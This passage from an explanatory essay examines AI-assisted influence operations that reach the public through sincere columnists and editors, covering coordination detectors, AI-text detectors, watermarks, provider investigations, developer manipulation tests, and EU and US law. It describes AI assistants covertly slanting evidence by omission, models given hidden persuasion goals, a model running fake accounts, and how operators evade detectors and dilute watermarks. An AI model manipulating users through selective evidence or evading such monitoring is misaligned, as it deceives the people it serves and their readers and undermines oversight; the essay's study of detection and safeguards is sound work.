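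In a planned campaign of the kind the argument describes, the AI would pursue the same aim across many conversations and give supporting material to people with an audience, who would present it as their own view. Lemoine, the users who posted manifestos and the supporters of GPT-4o all told the public that they were speaking up for an AI, which made them easy to find. A columnist who had unknowingly adopted an AI's case would look like any other columnist, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

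## Detecting influence that passes through sincere people

Influence operations are usually discovered because the people running them leave traces in their accounts' behaviour, the wording of their texts or the records of the companies whose tools they use. A sincere messenger unintentionally removes many of these traces. A columnist, for example, writes under her own name, publishes when her newspaper does and rewords the material she receives, so an investigator who looks only at her will find an honest journalist.

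### Accounts that act alike

Some methods look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020) examined a secret campaign of astroturfing, or faked grassroots support, by South Korea's intelligence service before the 2012 presidential election. Court proceedings had identified many of the accounts, which gave the researchers a rare set of known cases. They reasoned that the people behind such accounts are employees following orders and have little reason to be inventive. The accounts did tend to post identical messages almost simultaneously and to post during office hours.

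*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes newer methods, in which researchers list each account's actions, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag, and connect accounts that took the same action. A common measure of a connection's strength, Jaccard similarity, is the number of actions two accounts share divided by the number that either has taken. If two accounts have each posted ten links, eight of them the same, their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. With only one link in common, it is 1 ÷ 19, or 0.05. Investigators then examine the groups with the strongest connections.

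*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that the method assumes genuine users behave with some individuality. Language models have made that individuality much easier to fake. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most detectors depend on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing, and an operator with a language model can easily avoid all of these. The paper also cites the BotSim experiment, in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of AI-run accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts already vary their posting intervals and imitate the language of the communities they enter.

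Researchers could compare posts by meaning instead of wording, even across languages. It is still unclear how much coordination this would detect. *TeleTwin* set out to study that question by simulating discussion on Telegram.

Even a perfect comparison of meaning would prove little about sincere messengers. Suppose a lobby sends ten columnists ten different briefings against the driving charge. Their columns will share an argument but perhaps no wording or links, and each columnist has been publishing her own work for years. Dozens of other people may make the same argument that week because the council has just announced the charge. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls such independent convergence organic synchronization and describes distinguishing it from deliberate coordination as essential.

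### Organised and sincere people in the same campaign

Many campaigns involve both organised operators and sincere participants. In *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) studied three cases that were organised to different degrees. In the first, staff of the Internet Research Agency posed as American activists on both sides of arguments about Black Lives Matter, and genuine activists shared their posts. In the second, government-funded media worked alongside independent bloggers and sincere opponents of Western intervention in Syria to discredit the White Helmets. In the third, ordinary users largely sustained conspiracy theories about mass shootings and similar events on their own.

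Starbird and colleagues conclude that influence campaigns are often collaborative, and that many participants don't know they are collaborating. An operator can study what a community already believes, supply material that fits those beliefs, and amplify members who say something useful. The members add their own arguments, which the operator can then use.

A map of who shared what would show agents and sincere people as one cluster. The map wouldn't show which are which, because whether someone is an agent depends on whom he answers to, not on what he shared. In the Peruvian case, it might connect the Russian operators with some teachers, the reporters at Extra and a Polish politician. An investigator who treated everyone on the map as a Russian agent would be wrong about most of the people who made the operation succeed.

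### Detectors, watermarks and labels on images

An AI-text detector estimates from a document's wording whether a language model wrote it. The best detectors are now quite accurate on straightforward examples. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several and found that Pangram's false-alarm and miss rates were both close to zero. Some people are also good at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was AI-generated, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

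Political material is harder to classify. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) notes that people may edit, translate or summarise it, or mix it with real quotations. Detectors are also less reliable on short social media posts in several languages, according to *TeleTwin*.

A text detector is designed to determine whether a human or an AI wrote a text, so it can miss an AI's influence on the choice of evidence. If an AI chose the six studies a columnist discusses and she wrote every word herself, a perfect detector should correctly report that a human wrote the column.

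A watermark can give stronger evidence than a detector because the AI's developer puts a signal into the text on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed one such scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). For each new word, the software uses the previous word to mark part of the vocabulary "green", and the model favours green words. Anyone who knows the rule can check a text for the watermark by counting its green words.

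If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 words of ordinary text will contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text might contain 140, which is more than five standard deviations above that average. If the columnist keeps a 50-word passage and writes the other 150 words herself, the expected number falls to 35 + 75, or 110. About one unmarked text in eleven would contain at least that many, so a count of 110 doesn't prove that any of the text was watermarked.

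Images can carry provenance marks, such as a signed record of which camera or software produced them and how they were edited. These marks can help expose an invented author. OpenAI's online tool for recognising images made with its own software identified the author photographs of Ervin Hoskins and Ericka Feusier, two of the Iranian operation's supposed journalists, as AI-generated, according to Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a Spanish translation of a Washington Post report. By then editors had already published their articles. The same test would not detect influence passing through a real columnist, because her photograph would be genuine no matter who had supplied her evidence.

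### When most of the flags are wrong

Covertly supplied articles are probably rare, and a detector for something rare will raise many false alarms. Suppose newspapers publish 100,000 opinion articles in a year, and 500 of them relay covertly supplied material. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 450 articles correctly and 1,990 wrongly, so only 18 per cent of its flags will be right. For half of them to be right, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45 per cent.

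A second test would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both tests would flag 405 of the covert articles and about 40 of the others, so 91 per cent of the articles flagged twice would be covert. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, since both tests could easily flag an unusual but honest writer.

An editor might use an AI-text detector to look for covert influence. At three large American newspapers, the detector Pangram flagged 4.56 per cent of opinion pieces. At that rate, it would flag 4,560 of the 100,000 articles. Even if Pangram made no mistakes and all 500 covert articles were among those flagged, 89 per cent of the flagged articles would be by writers who had used AI without relaying anything covert.

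Even the writers of the 450 correctly flagged articles may have relayed the material in good faith. An editor would need evidence of what the writer knew to make a fair accusation, and neither kind of detector provides it.

False accusations can harm a community as well as a writer. Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, told the Post that its members already accuse one another of being bots or fake accounts over disagreements, and that the Iranian operation made this worse. Infobae reports his concern that the community's trust is at stake. An operation can therefore keep doing damage after investigators have exposed it.

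People writing in a second language are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven early detectors of AI-written text on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays. Newer detectors may well do better. But an editor who has just read about an Iranian operation is likely to be most suspicious of foreign contributors, and so will find a false alarm about one of them more believable.

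### What AI companies can see

A company that runs an AI model can see what its users ask for, including drafts and instructions that never become public. If an operator uses the model himself, the company can detect him even when the people who spread his message are sincere. OpenAI connected the operations of 2026 with people in Russia and Iran in this way.

The investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts. The operators who had requested them wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. One operator also kept asking for Russian summaries of posts from a group of Telegram channels, including one that posed as an American news outlet, though a real American outlet would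 have had little use for such summaries.

Outsiders could see some of the other clues.

| Clue | Operation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in Russian to hide Russian origins | Burke Institute | OpenAI |
| Articles copied from other websites | Burke Institute | Anyone who searched for the text |
| A phrase that looked translated from a Slavic language | Burke Institute | Any reader who recognised it |
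| Instructions in Persian for articles in English | Iranian articles | OpenAI |
| Location information on social media accounts | Iranian articles | Anyone who opened the profile details |
| Internal reports about salaries and staff | Social Research Center | OpenAI |

An article about German politics contained the odd phrase "the Svetofor coalition". Germans named their coalition of red, yellow and green parties after a traffic light, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A machine translation had apparently left the word untranslated. The supposed American outlet on Telegram promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

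Reporters could check the institute's claims without access to anyone's records. Fortune (2026) contacted a listed author, who hadn't known the website was using her name, and found that some of the other listed experts had died before the institute existed. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages, showed that the site existed in February 2025 but had published nothing before October. Such archives can miss pages, however, and OpenAI dates the earliest articles in its sample to September.

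In the Iranian case, Hoskins's biography called him an American freelance writer. But X showed that his account was connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram placed his account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). These locations are good evidence that his American identity was invented. They would be much weaker evidence against a real journalist, who might be travelling or using a VPN for protection.

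The Social Research Center would have been the hardest of these to expose from outside, because its staff and their research were genuine. An outsider might have discovered that its director, Mia Clark, did not exist, but would not have seen the reports in which her creators discussed hiring and pay. Without those reports, the outsider could not have ruled out an ordinary fraud.

Outsiders have uncovered invented writers before. The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* describes a network that used at least 19 invented experts to place more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications in 2019 and 2020. The pieces praised the United Arab Emirates and attacked its rivals. Marc Owen Jones, a university researcher in Qatar, first noticed suspicious posts by some of the invented experts.

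Reporters then connected the experts through their shared traits. Most wrote for the same two linked websites, and their Twitter accounts dated from March or April 2020. They claimed false qualifications on LinkedIn and used fake or stolen photographs, altered so that an image search wouldn't find the originals. This approach would probably have missed nineteen real writers who had each received a briefing, because their careers and photographs would have been genuine.

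Providers' records have gaps as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. They can also run open models on their own computers, where no company sees their requests. Companies can fill some gaps by sharing what they find. According to Brandt, Meta disrupted activity related to the Burke Institute after it reviewed information from OpenAI. Two years earlier, a Meta report had prompted the OpenAI investigation described in *Operation “Stop News”* (2024).

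Even with good records, investigators may be unable to prove a connection. In one case, an account that posted a ChatGPT-generated cartoon of President Trump had also posted images previously shared by an operation of Chinese origin. OpenAI thought this suggested a link between the two operations but did not prove one.

Brandt wants AI companies to publish such findings regularly, as social media companies have learned to do, so that researchers and other companies can follow them up. But operators can read the reports too, and *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that they may adapt when investigators disclose how they detected a campaign.

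Provider records are much less useful when the messenger is the user. If a lobby has slanted the columnist's assistant, the records of her conversation will contain a reasonable question and six accurate summaries. To find the slant, the provider would have to examine journalists' research, and some journalists would object because their questions could reveal confidential sources.

### Following a claim to its source

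Investigators can trace a claim through dated articles and posts back to its earliest version. They look for shared wording, links between articles and mistakes that later versions repeat. This works well when each publication copies the one before it, as when a story passes from an obscure website to a newspaper.

Investigators may be unable to trace influence back past a sincere messenger, even when she hides nothing. She may not mention the briefing because journalists receive dozens, and a private email or chatbot conversation leaves no public page to find. Her citations lead only to the researchers who did the six studies.

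The studies that people choose to cite might be a clue. If two columnists each picked six of the fifteen studies of driving charges at random, the chance of picking the same six would be 1 in 5,005. But an honest opponent of the charge who looked for all the evidence on her side would also choose the six that found a loss of trade. A match therefore makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show that anybody supplied the list.

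A shared mistake is better evidence. If both columns give the same wrong date for one of the studies, the writers probably relied on the same summary. It could have come from a lobby's briefing, an earlier article or a chatbot they both use, and an investigator would need to ask the writers which.

### What writers and editors can check

One of Hoskins's columns appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. PeaceVoice, a small progressive organisation in Oregon, had offered it to the paper. The editor, David Adlerstein, told the Post that he doesn't normally run PeaceVoice's columns, because the area is strongly Republican, but he found this one thoughtful rather than a shrill attack on Trump. He didn't check the author, because PeaceVoice had been sending him articles for years.

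Tom Hastings, the founder of PeaceVoice, had thought the article was authentic. He told the Post that he saw legitimate criticism of the war in it and nothing especially favourable to Iran, and he may have been right about the content. The article prompted a letter to the editor, which Adlerstein said was unusual for an opinion piece on a national subject. Hoskins had gained the trust of two honest people, the second of whom relied on the first.

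The simplest check is whether the contributor exists. If Hoskins sends another article, Hastings will insist on a Zoom call, which he says is the best he can do for now. A call would make invented journalists harder to maintain, since an operator with seven of them would need a different face for each. Brandt notes that operators can already generate videos of people talking to a camera, so the call should include questions the contributor can't prepare for.

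PeaceVoice has also tightened its existing policy against AI. Such a rule mainly restrains honest contributors, since an operator who has invented a journalist will probably lie about using ChatGPT too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* advises editors to check who submitted an article and how it reached them, as well as the text itself.

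None of this would stop a sincere writer with slanted material, because she is who she claims to be. An editor learns more by asking who suggested her sources, what she searched for, and whether she found anything that pointed the other way. Support for asking these questions comes more from calculation than from experiments. In the training course example, the columnist could reach the right answer once she knew how the lobby had selected its studies.

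Better evidence supports checking who is behind an unfamiliar organisation. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by its professional appearance. The fact-checkers soon left it to see what other sources said about the organisation, and they reached better conclusions in less time. A few minutes of this kind of checking would have raised doubts about the Burke Institute.

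Searching for contrary evidence can backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett et al., 2024) found that people became more likely to believe false articles after searching online to evaluate them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. An AI assistant isn't a dependable remedy either, since telling models to look for contrary evidence made one more accurate and another less accurate. The columnist would do better to begin with a systematic review, which explains how its authors searched for studies and which ones they left out.

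She can also test whether her sources are independent by tracing each one's information to its origin. This takes time, but unlike a judgement about somebody's honesty, it gives her an answer she can show her editor.

### One assistant with many users

The hardest influence to detect involves no coordination. Suppose hundreds of columnists ask the same assistant about transport, housing and schools, and its answers all lean slightly the same way. Nobody briefs the columnists, and they don't know one another. A detector that compares the meaning of their columns might mistake them for a coordinated campaign, because the columnists got similar arguments from the same model.

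A small slant is almost impossible to notice from a single conversation. Suppose 40 per cent of the relevant studies count against a policy, but the assistant chooses such studies 45 per cent of the time. A columnist who receives six studies will get 2.7 unfavourable ones on average instead of 2.4. Across 400 columnists, about 1,080 of the 2,400 studies will be unfavourable instead of 960. If each choice were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 50, so a difference of 120 would be strong evidence of a slant.

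The choices would not be fully independent, because an assistant may give the same studies to everyone who asks the same question. An auditor might learn little more from 400 answers about driving charges than from the first ten, and would learn more by spreading the questions over many subjects.

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannak and colleagues (2013) had 200 people run the same Google searches from their own accounts and compared the results with those from control accounts. On average, 11.7 per cent of results differed because of personalisation. A similar audit of AI assistants could reveal whether they give journalists different evidence than they give other people. The auditors would need real journalists to donate their conversations, because an assistant might treat a new test account as an ordinary user.

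Comparing users with one another won't reveal a slant if the assistant leans the same way for everyone. Comparing the assistant with other companies' assistants may not help much either, since models from different developers lean the same way on many topics. Researchers can sometimes change the system's instructions and see whether the slant disappears, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok, but only if the company has published those instructions.

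Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing the assistant's choices with a complete set of the evidence, as Xiao and colleagues did for 36 debate questions. But someone has to assemble each set, decide which studies are good enough to include, and keep it up to date. That is feasible for the fifteen studies on driving charges, but it would be very laborious for every subject columnists might ask an assistant about.

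## Developers' tests, laws and other safeguards

An auditor can find that an assistant favors one side, but only the developer can correct it, whether by choice or because a law requires it. Most existing safeguards cover what an AI does to its user or what an operator does with the AI. The columnist's forty thousand readers have no contact with the AI or its operator, so a safeguard may protect her and still leave them exposed to the AI's influence.

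### How developers test for manipulation

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest developer tests of manipulation on its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy studies, participants first rated their view of a proposal from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards containing arguments about it, while the others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics on half of the people it talked to, and not to deceive the other half or invent anything.

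Participants then rated the proposal again. They could also offer to sign a petition, or donate part of a small bonus to an organisation that shared their view. The organisations were fictitious, as participants learned at the end. These tasks test whether a change of opinion is strong enough to affect what someone does.

A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they hadn't. The two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on people's views of policy, and both had more effect than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. Developers therefore can't judge how much a model influences people by counting the tactics it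 uses.

The eight tactics counted also do not include leaving out evidence, the method that matters most for the columnist. An assistant that gave her six accurate summaries and withheld nine others would score zero.

The comparison group has a similar limitation. The researchers chose the cards to favour one side, so the people who read them also received curated evidence. The studies show how much a conversation adds to a slanted selection, but not the effect of the selection itself, which could be substantial. In the health studies, the cards strengthened people's existing preferences more often than the model did when it had no instruction to manipulate. Participants also had to stay in the study's browser window, so unlike a columnist, they couldn't look anything up.

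Testing a model on simulated people is cheaper than testing it on real ones. In MakeMeSay, a test that OpenAI used in early 2025, one model tries to get another to say a word without realizing it is the codeword. The second model is unwitting, but the test ends when it says the codeword, so it doesn't measure any effect on a listener. Simulations can also give misleading results. Google DeepMind's researchers found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

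No developer appears to have published a test on people who hear an AI's message from someone else. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they studied one-to-one conversations and did not assess the use of models to produce material for influence campaigns.

Their method could be extended, though. People who agreed to sign the petition could also write a short statement of support. Researchers could show these statements to one new group of readers, and show a second group statements by people who had seen a balanced set of cards. Suppose the first group's views moved one point further than the second's, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,500 readers in each group, or somewhat more if many readers saw the same statement. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited over ten times as many people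 for their levers study as both groups would need combined.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for preventing severe harm from its models, once listed four risks to track: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. Influence through columnists would probably fail the last, since it works slowly and later evidence can sometimes reverse it. It might also fail the measurability criterion, because nobody has measured it, though a risk can fail both and still be serious.

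OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that an anonymous AI safety researcher thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a chemical weapon. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for further research.

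OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, the company would not release a model rated above medium. Changing the rules therefore removed a possible obstacle to future releases, though that may not be why OpenAI changed them.

The new arrangement isn't clearly worse at guarding against influence through other people. An investigation of accounts found the Russian research centre, which a test of one model talking to one person would have missed. But there is no suspicious account to close if an assistant favours one side because of its training or has an aim of its own.

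Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's plans, partly because of regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, a category that includes influence operations. It sets out three levels of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation, which OpenAI still thinks is best handled by monitoring after release. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, and hundreds of slightly slanted columns would be hard to describe as an incident.

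Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The reason was a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not its persuasiveness.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, comes closer to addressing the columnist's problem. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes an example from it in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. A good answer reports what both supporters and critics think of the decision instead of quietly adopting the Democratic view.

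According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer from somebody's opinions that they want one. This would protect the columnist from an assistant that flatters her, but perhaps not from a lobby, which could build the assistant and, as its developer, ask for the lobby's perspective. An earlier version of the Model Spec, summarised in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told the model not to facilitate targeted manipulation of political views. To apply such a rule here, the model would have to detect that the columnist didn't know about the lobby's instructions. OpenAI also warns that its models don't yet behave fully as the document describes.

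Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. When a model reaches such a threshold, the company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model. In July 2026, Google DeepMind listed version 3.1 of the policy, from April 2026, as the latest.

Under the 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model", in high-stakes settings and with severe harm as the likely result. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the concern as "direct human-AI interactions". If a model changed a newspaper columnist's mind, harm to her readers might count, even though they had not interacted with the model themselves.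 But the company's published studies would not detect that harm, because they examine only the people who talked to the model.

Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and advises against very costly security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Journalists and experts are an important part of that defence, but an operator would also want to work through them.

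The framework treats manipulation as misuse, so its manipulation threshold covers people using a model to manipulate others. A separate threshold covers models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. Neither threshold covers an assistant that unintentionally favors one side when choosing evidence.

Anthropic relies more on rules of use and investigations. Its usage policy forbids influence operations, and in April 2025 the company reported stopping one that had used its model Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media accounts. Claude had also decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic writes that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant hiding a lobby's instructions from the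 columnist would fail this test, but one with an accidental bias would pass because it would not know there was anything to disclose.

### What European law covers

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament worried about a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy optional. The final code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess their most powerful models for four risks, including harmful manipulation.

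The code's description of the risk includes the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe, particularly when people can't reasonably detect the influence. It doesn't require each member of the population to have used the AI, so the columnist's readers could count. But the code leaves measuring the risk largely to the developers, who may commit themselves to very little. OpenAI's framework, for example, has no levels for manipulation.

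Article 5 of the Act goes further and bans some manipulative AI outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To show that a lobby's secretly slanted assistant broke it, a regulator would have to establish four things:

1. The assistant used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
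2. Their aim or effect was to distort somebody's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing that person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore made a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The columnist's case might satisfy the first three conditions. The lobby deceived her about the state of the research, she couldn't make an informed judgement, and she wrote a different column than she otherwise would have. The fourth condition allows the harm to fall on other people, so the ban can in principle cover influence that passes through a messenger.

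The difficulty is that the harm may be too small. The Act's preamble mentions important effects on health and financial interests, and a reader who has only come to oppose a driving charge has suffered neither. A column that persuaded people to stop taking a necessary medicine would make a much stronger case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* observes that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Its researchers also measured smaller effects, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

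There is good reason for the harm condition, however, because without it the ban could cover ordinary advertising and political campaigning, where people often select facts that suit them. Officials would then have to decide which one-sided arguments had impaired the public's judgement, and a government could easily decide that its critics' arguments had done so.

Article 50(4) relies on disclosure instead. Anyone who professionally uses an AI system to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text was artificially generated or altered. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that summer postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but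 left this duty in place.

| What happens | Does Article 50(4) require disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A company's website publishes AI-written news that nobody has reviewed | Yes |
| The columnist has an AI draft her column, then reviews it, and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility | No, because of the exemption |
| An AI chooses her six studies and she writes every word herself | No, because the text isn't artificial |
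| A reader posts an AI-written comment about the charge as a private citizen | No, because personal use isn't covered |

The law therefore requires the least from the messengers people trust most. A European outlet that edited and published one of the Iranian operation's articles might also have qualified for the exemption, even though the operators would have deceived its editor.

The exemption makes sense for errors that an editor can see. Someone who takes responsibility for a text has a reason to check it, and without the exemption a newspaper would have to put the same label on a column that AI proofread as on one that AI invented. But a reviewer who has only six of the fifteen studies can't notice that the other nine were left out.

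Removing the exemption would probably do little for readers. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, people who learned that an AI had written a message found it just as persuasive. Readers also wouldn't learn from a label who had configured the assistant or what it had left out, and the columnist couldn't tell them because she doesn't know.

### American rules on foreign agents

The main American law on hidden foreign sponsors is the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. It requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political or publicity work in the United States at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or an individual. The Act also covers people who work for an intermediary that a foreign principal directs or largely funds.

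That definition doesn't explicitly require an agent to know who the principal is, so a freelancer who accepts assignments from a front organisation could meet it unknowingly. But failure to comply is a crime only if it is wilful, and someone who honestly believes the front is independent could hardly commit it. A separate offence, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, applies to someone who has agreed to work under that government's direction or control.

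In the Tenet Media case, prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiring to violate the registration act and to launder money. They did not charge the six commentators. This seems to place the blame correctly, but the charges did not warn the commentators' viewers while the videos were appearing.

The Act is less likely to apply to the columnist than to the commentators. If a foreign government had slanted her assistant, it would have influenced her without asking her for anything, so she probably wouldn't be its agent. The Act also exempts genuine academic work, and genuine journalism by American news organisations that meet its limits on foreign ownership and control. An AI with an aim of its own isn't a foreign principal, since the law recognises only people and organisations as foreign principals.

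Enforcement of these laws has also narrowed. In February 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and otherwise to focus on civil enforcement and guidance.

If Congress required anyone who repeats a foreign government's message, knowingly or not, to register, people could be punished for having been deceived or for sincerely holding an opinion that a foreign government shares. Russia has used such a label against critics. Under its law on "foreign agents", first passed in 2012, the authorities have labelled independent media, charities and individual journalists, often with little evidence that a foreign state directed them.

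### Reports, audits and disclosure

Brandt recommends that AI companies publish regular threat reports, which would put no new duties on messengers. OpenAI's report on the invented journalists gave editors names to search for, and at least one outlet reviewed its procedures as a result. Musulan and colleagues warn that operators can learn from the reports too. Companies also decide what to include, and they have less reason to publicise a slant in their own products than an attack by somebody else.

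A report can also harm honest people. Anyone who searches for the Social Research Center will now learn that it was a Russian front, which could hurt the careers of researchers who thought they were working for a real institute. A company could tell such people privately before publishing, much as the US Senate committee wanted the CIA to tell academics it was using them. But one of them might ask the supposed director about it and alert the operators. If the operation is still running, this risk may justify a short delay in telling the messengers, but not in telling the public that they were unwitting.

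Outside audits would address the slant that threat reports leave out. Developers already do some testing themselves. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a method that compares the quality of a model's replies to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. A model could pass by writing equally good essays for and against driving charges, and still choose six unfavourable studies when the columnist asked a neutral question. To protect her readers, an audit would have to examine which evidence the model chooses.

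Auditors must also decide what a fair choice of studies would be. As the model of a scrupulously balanced journalist showed, citing equal numbers of studies on each side would be wrong for a question on which most of the research agrees. Reasonable people will disagree about which studies are good enough to count, and a government that decided this could impose a slant of its own. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". His critics objected that an administration with strong political views was in no position to define neutrality.

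Audits would be easier to defend if several independent groups published their measurements and methods, and no authority set a pass mark. A newspaper could then choose an assistant the way it chooses a news agency. Auditors would also need to see the instructions an assistant runs on, as researchers could with X's feature. Companies may reply that publishing instructions helps competitors and people trying to get round the rules. That is a fair objection to publishing all the instructions, but a weaker one to showing them to auditors in confidence.

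The third proposal is for think tanks to disclose who funds them and creators to disclose who pays them. This would help when a sponsor simply goes unmentioned, but it works badly when the sponsor lies, because an unwitting person can disclose only what he believes. Tenet's commentators could have named Eduard Grigoriann, and the centre's researchers could have named Mia Clark, but neither existed. Somebody would have to verify the names, as banks do when they check who really owns a company.

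Compulsory disclosure can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Donors to unpopular causes may fear losing their jobs or being harassed. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state, holding that it burdened freedom of association too heavily. A rule limited to large payments for political work would be easier to justify than one that covered every donation.

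Any of these rules should leave room for ordinary advocacy. A retailers' association that sends the columnist six studies under its own name is doing its normal work, and she knows to ask the other side. She could reasonably tell her readers that the association supplied the studies. Similarly, if an AI had searched for the evidence, she would inform them better by saying so than by saying only that she had used AI, which might mean just that it had corrected her spelling.

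Making assistants refuse political research would be the wrong way to protect readers. Without an assistant, the columnist might read one press release and no studies. If developers faced heavy penalties for any slanted answer, they might make their assistants refuse questions about driving charges. Writers with research staff would then manage much better than those without.

An assistant could instead show her what it had searched for, how many relevant studies it had found on each side, and why it had chosen these six. An experiment could test whether real writers would read such a list or change their columns because of it. The list would help most against accidental bias, since a lobby that built the assistant could make it report that only six studies exist.
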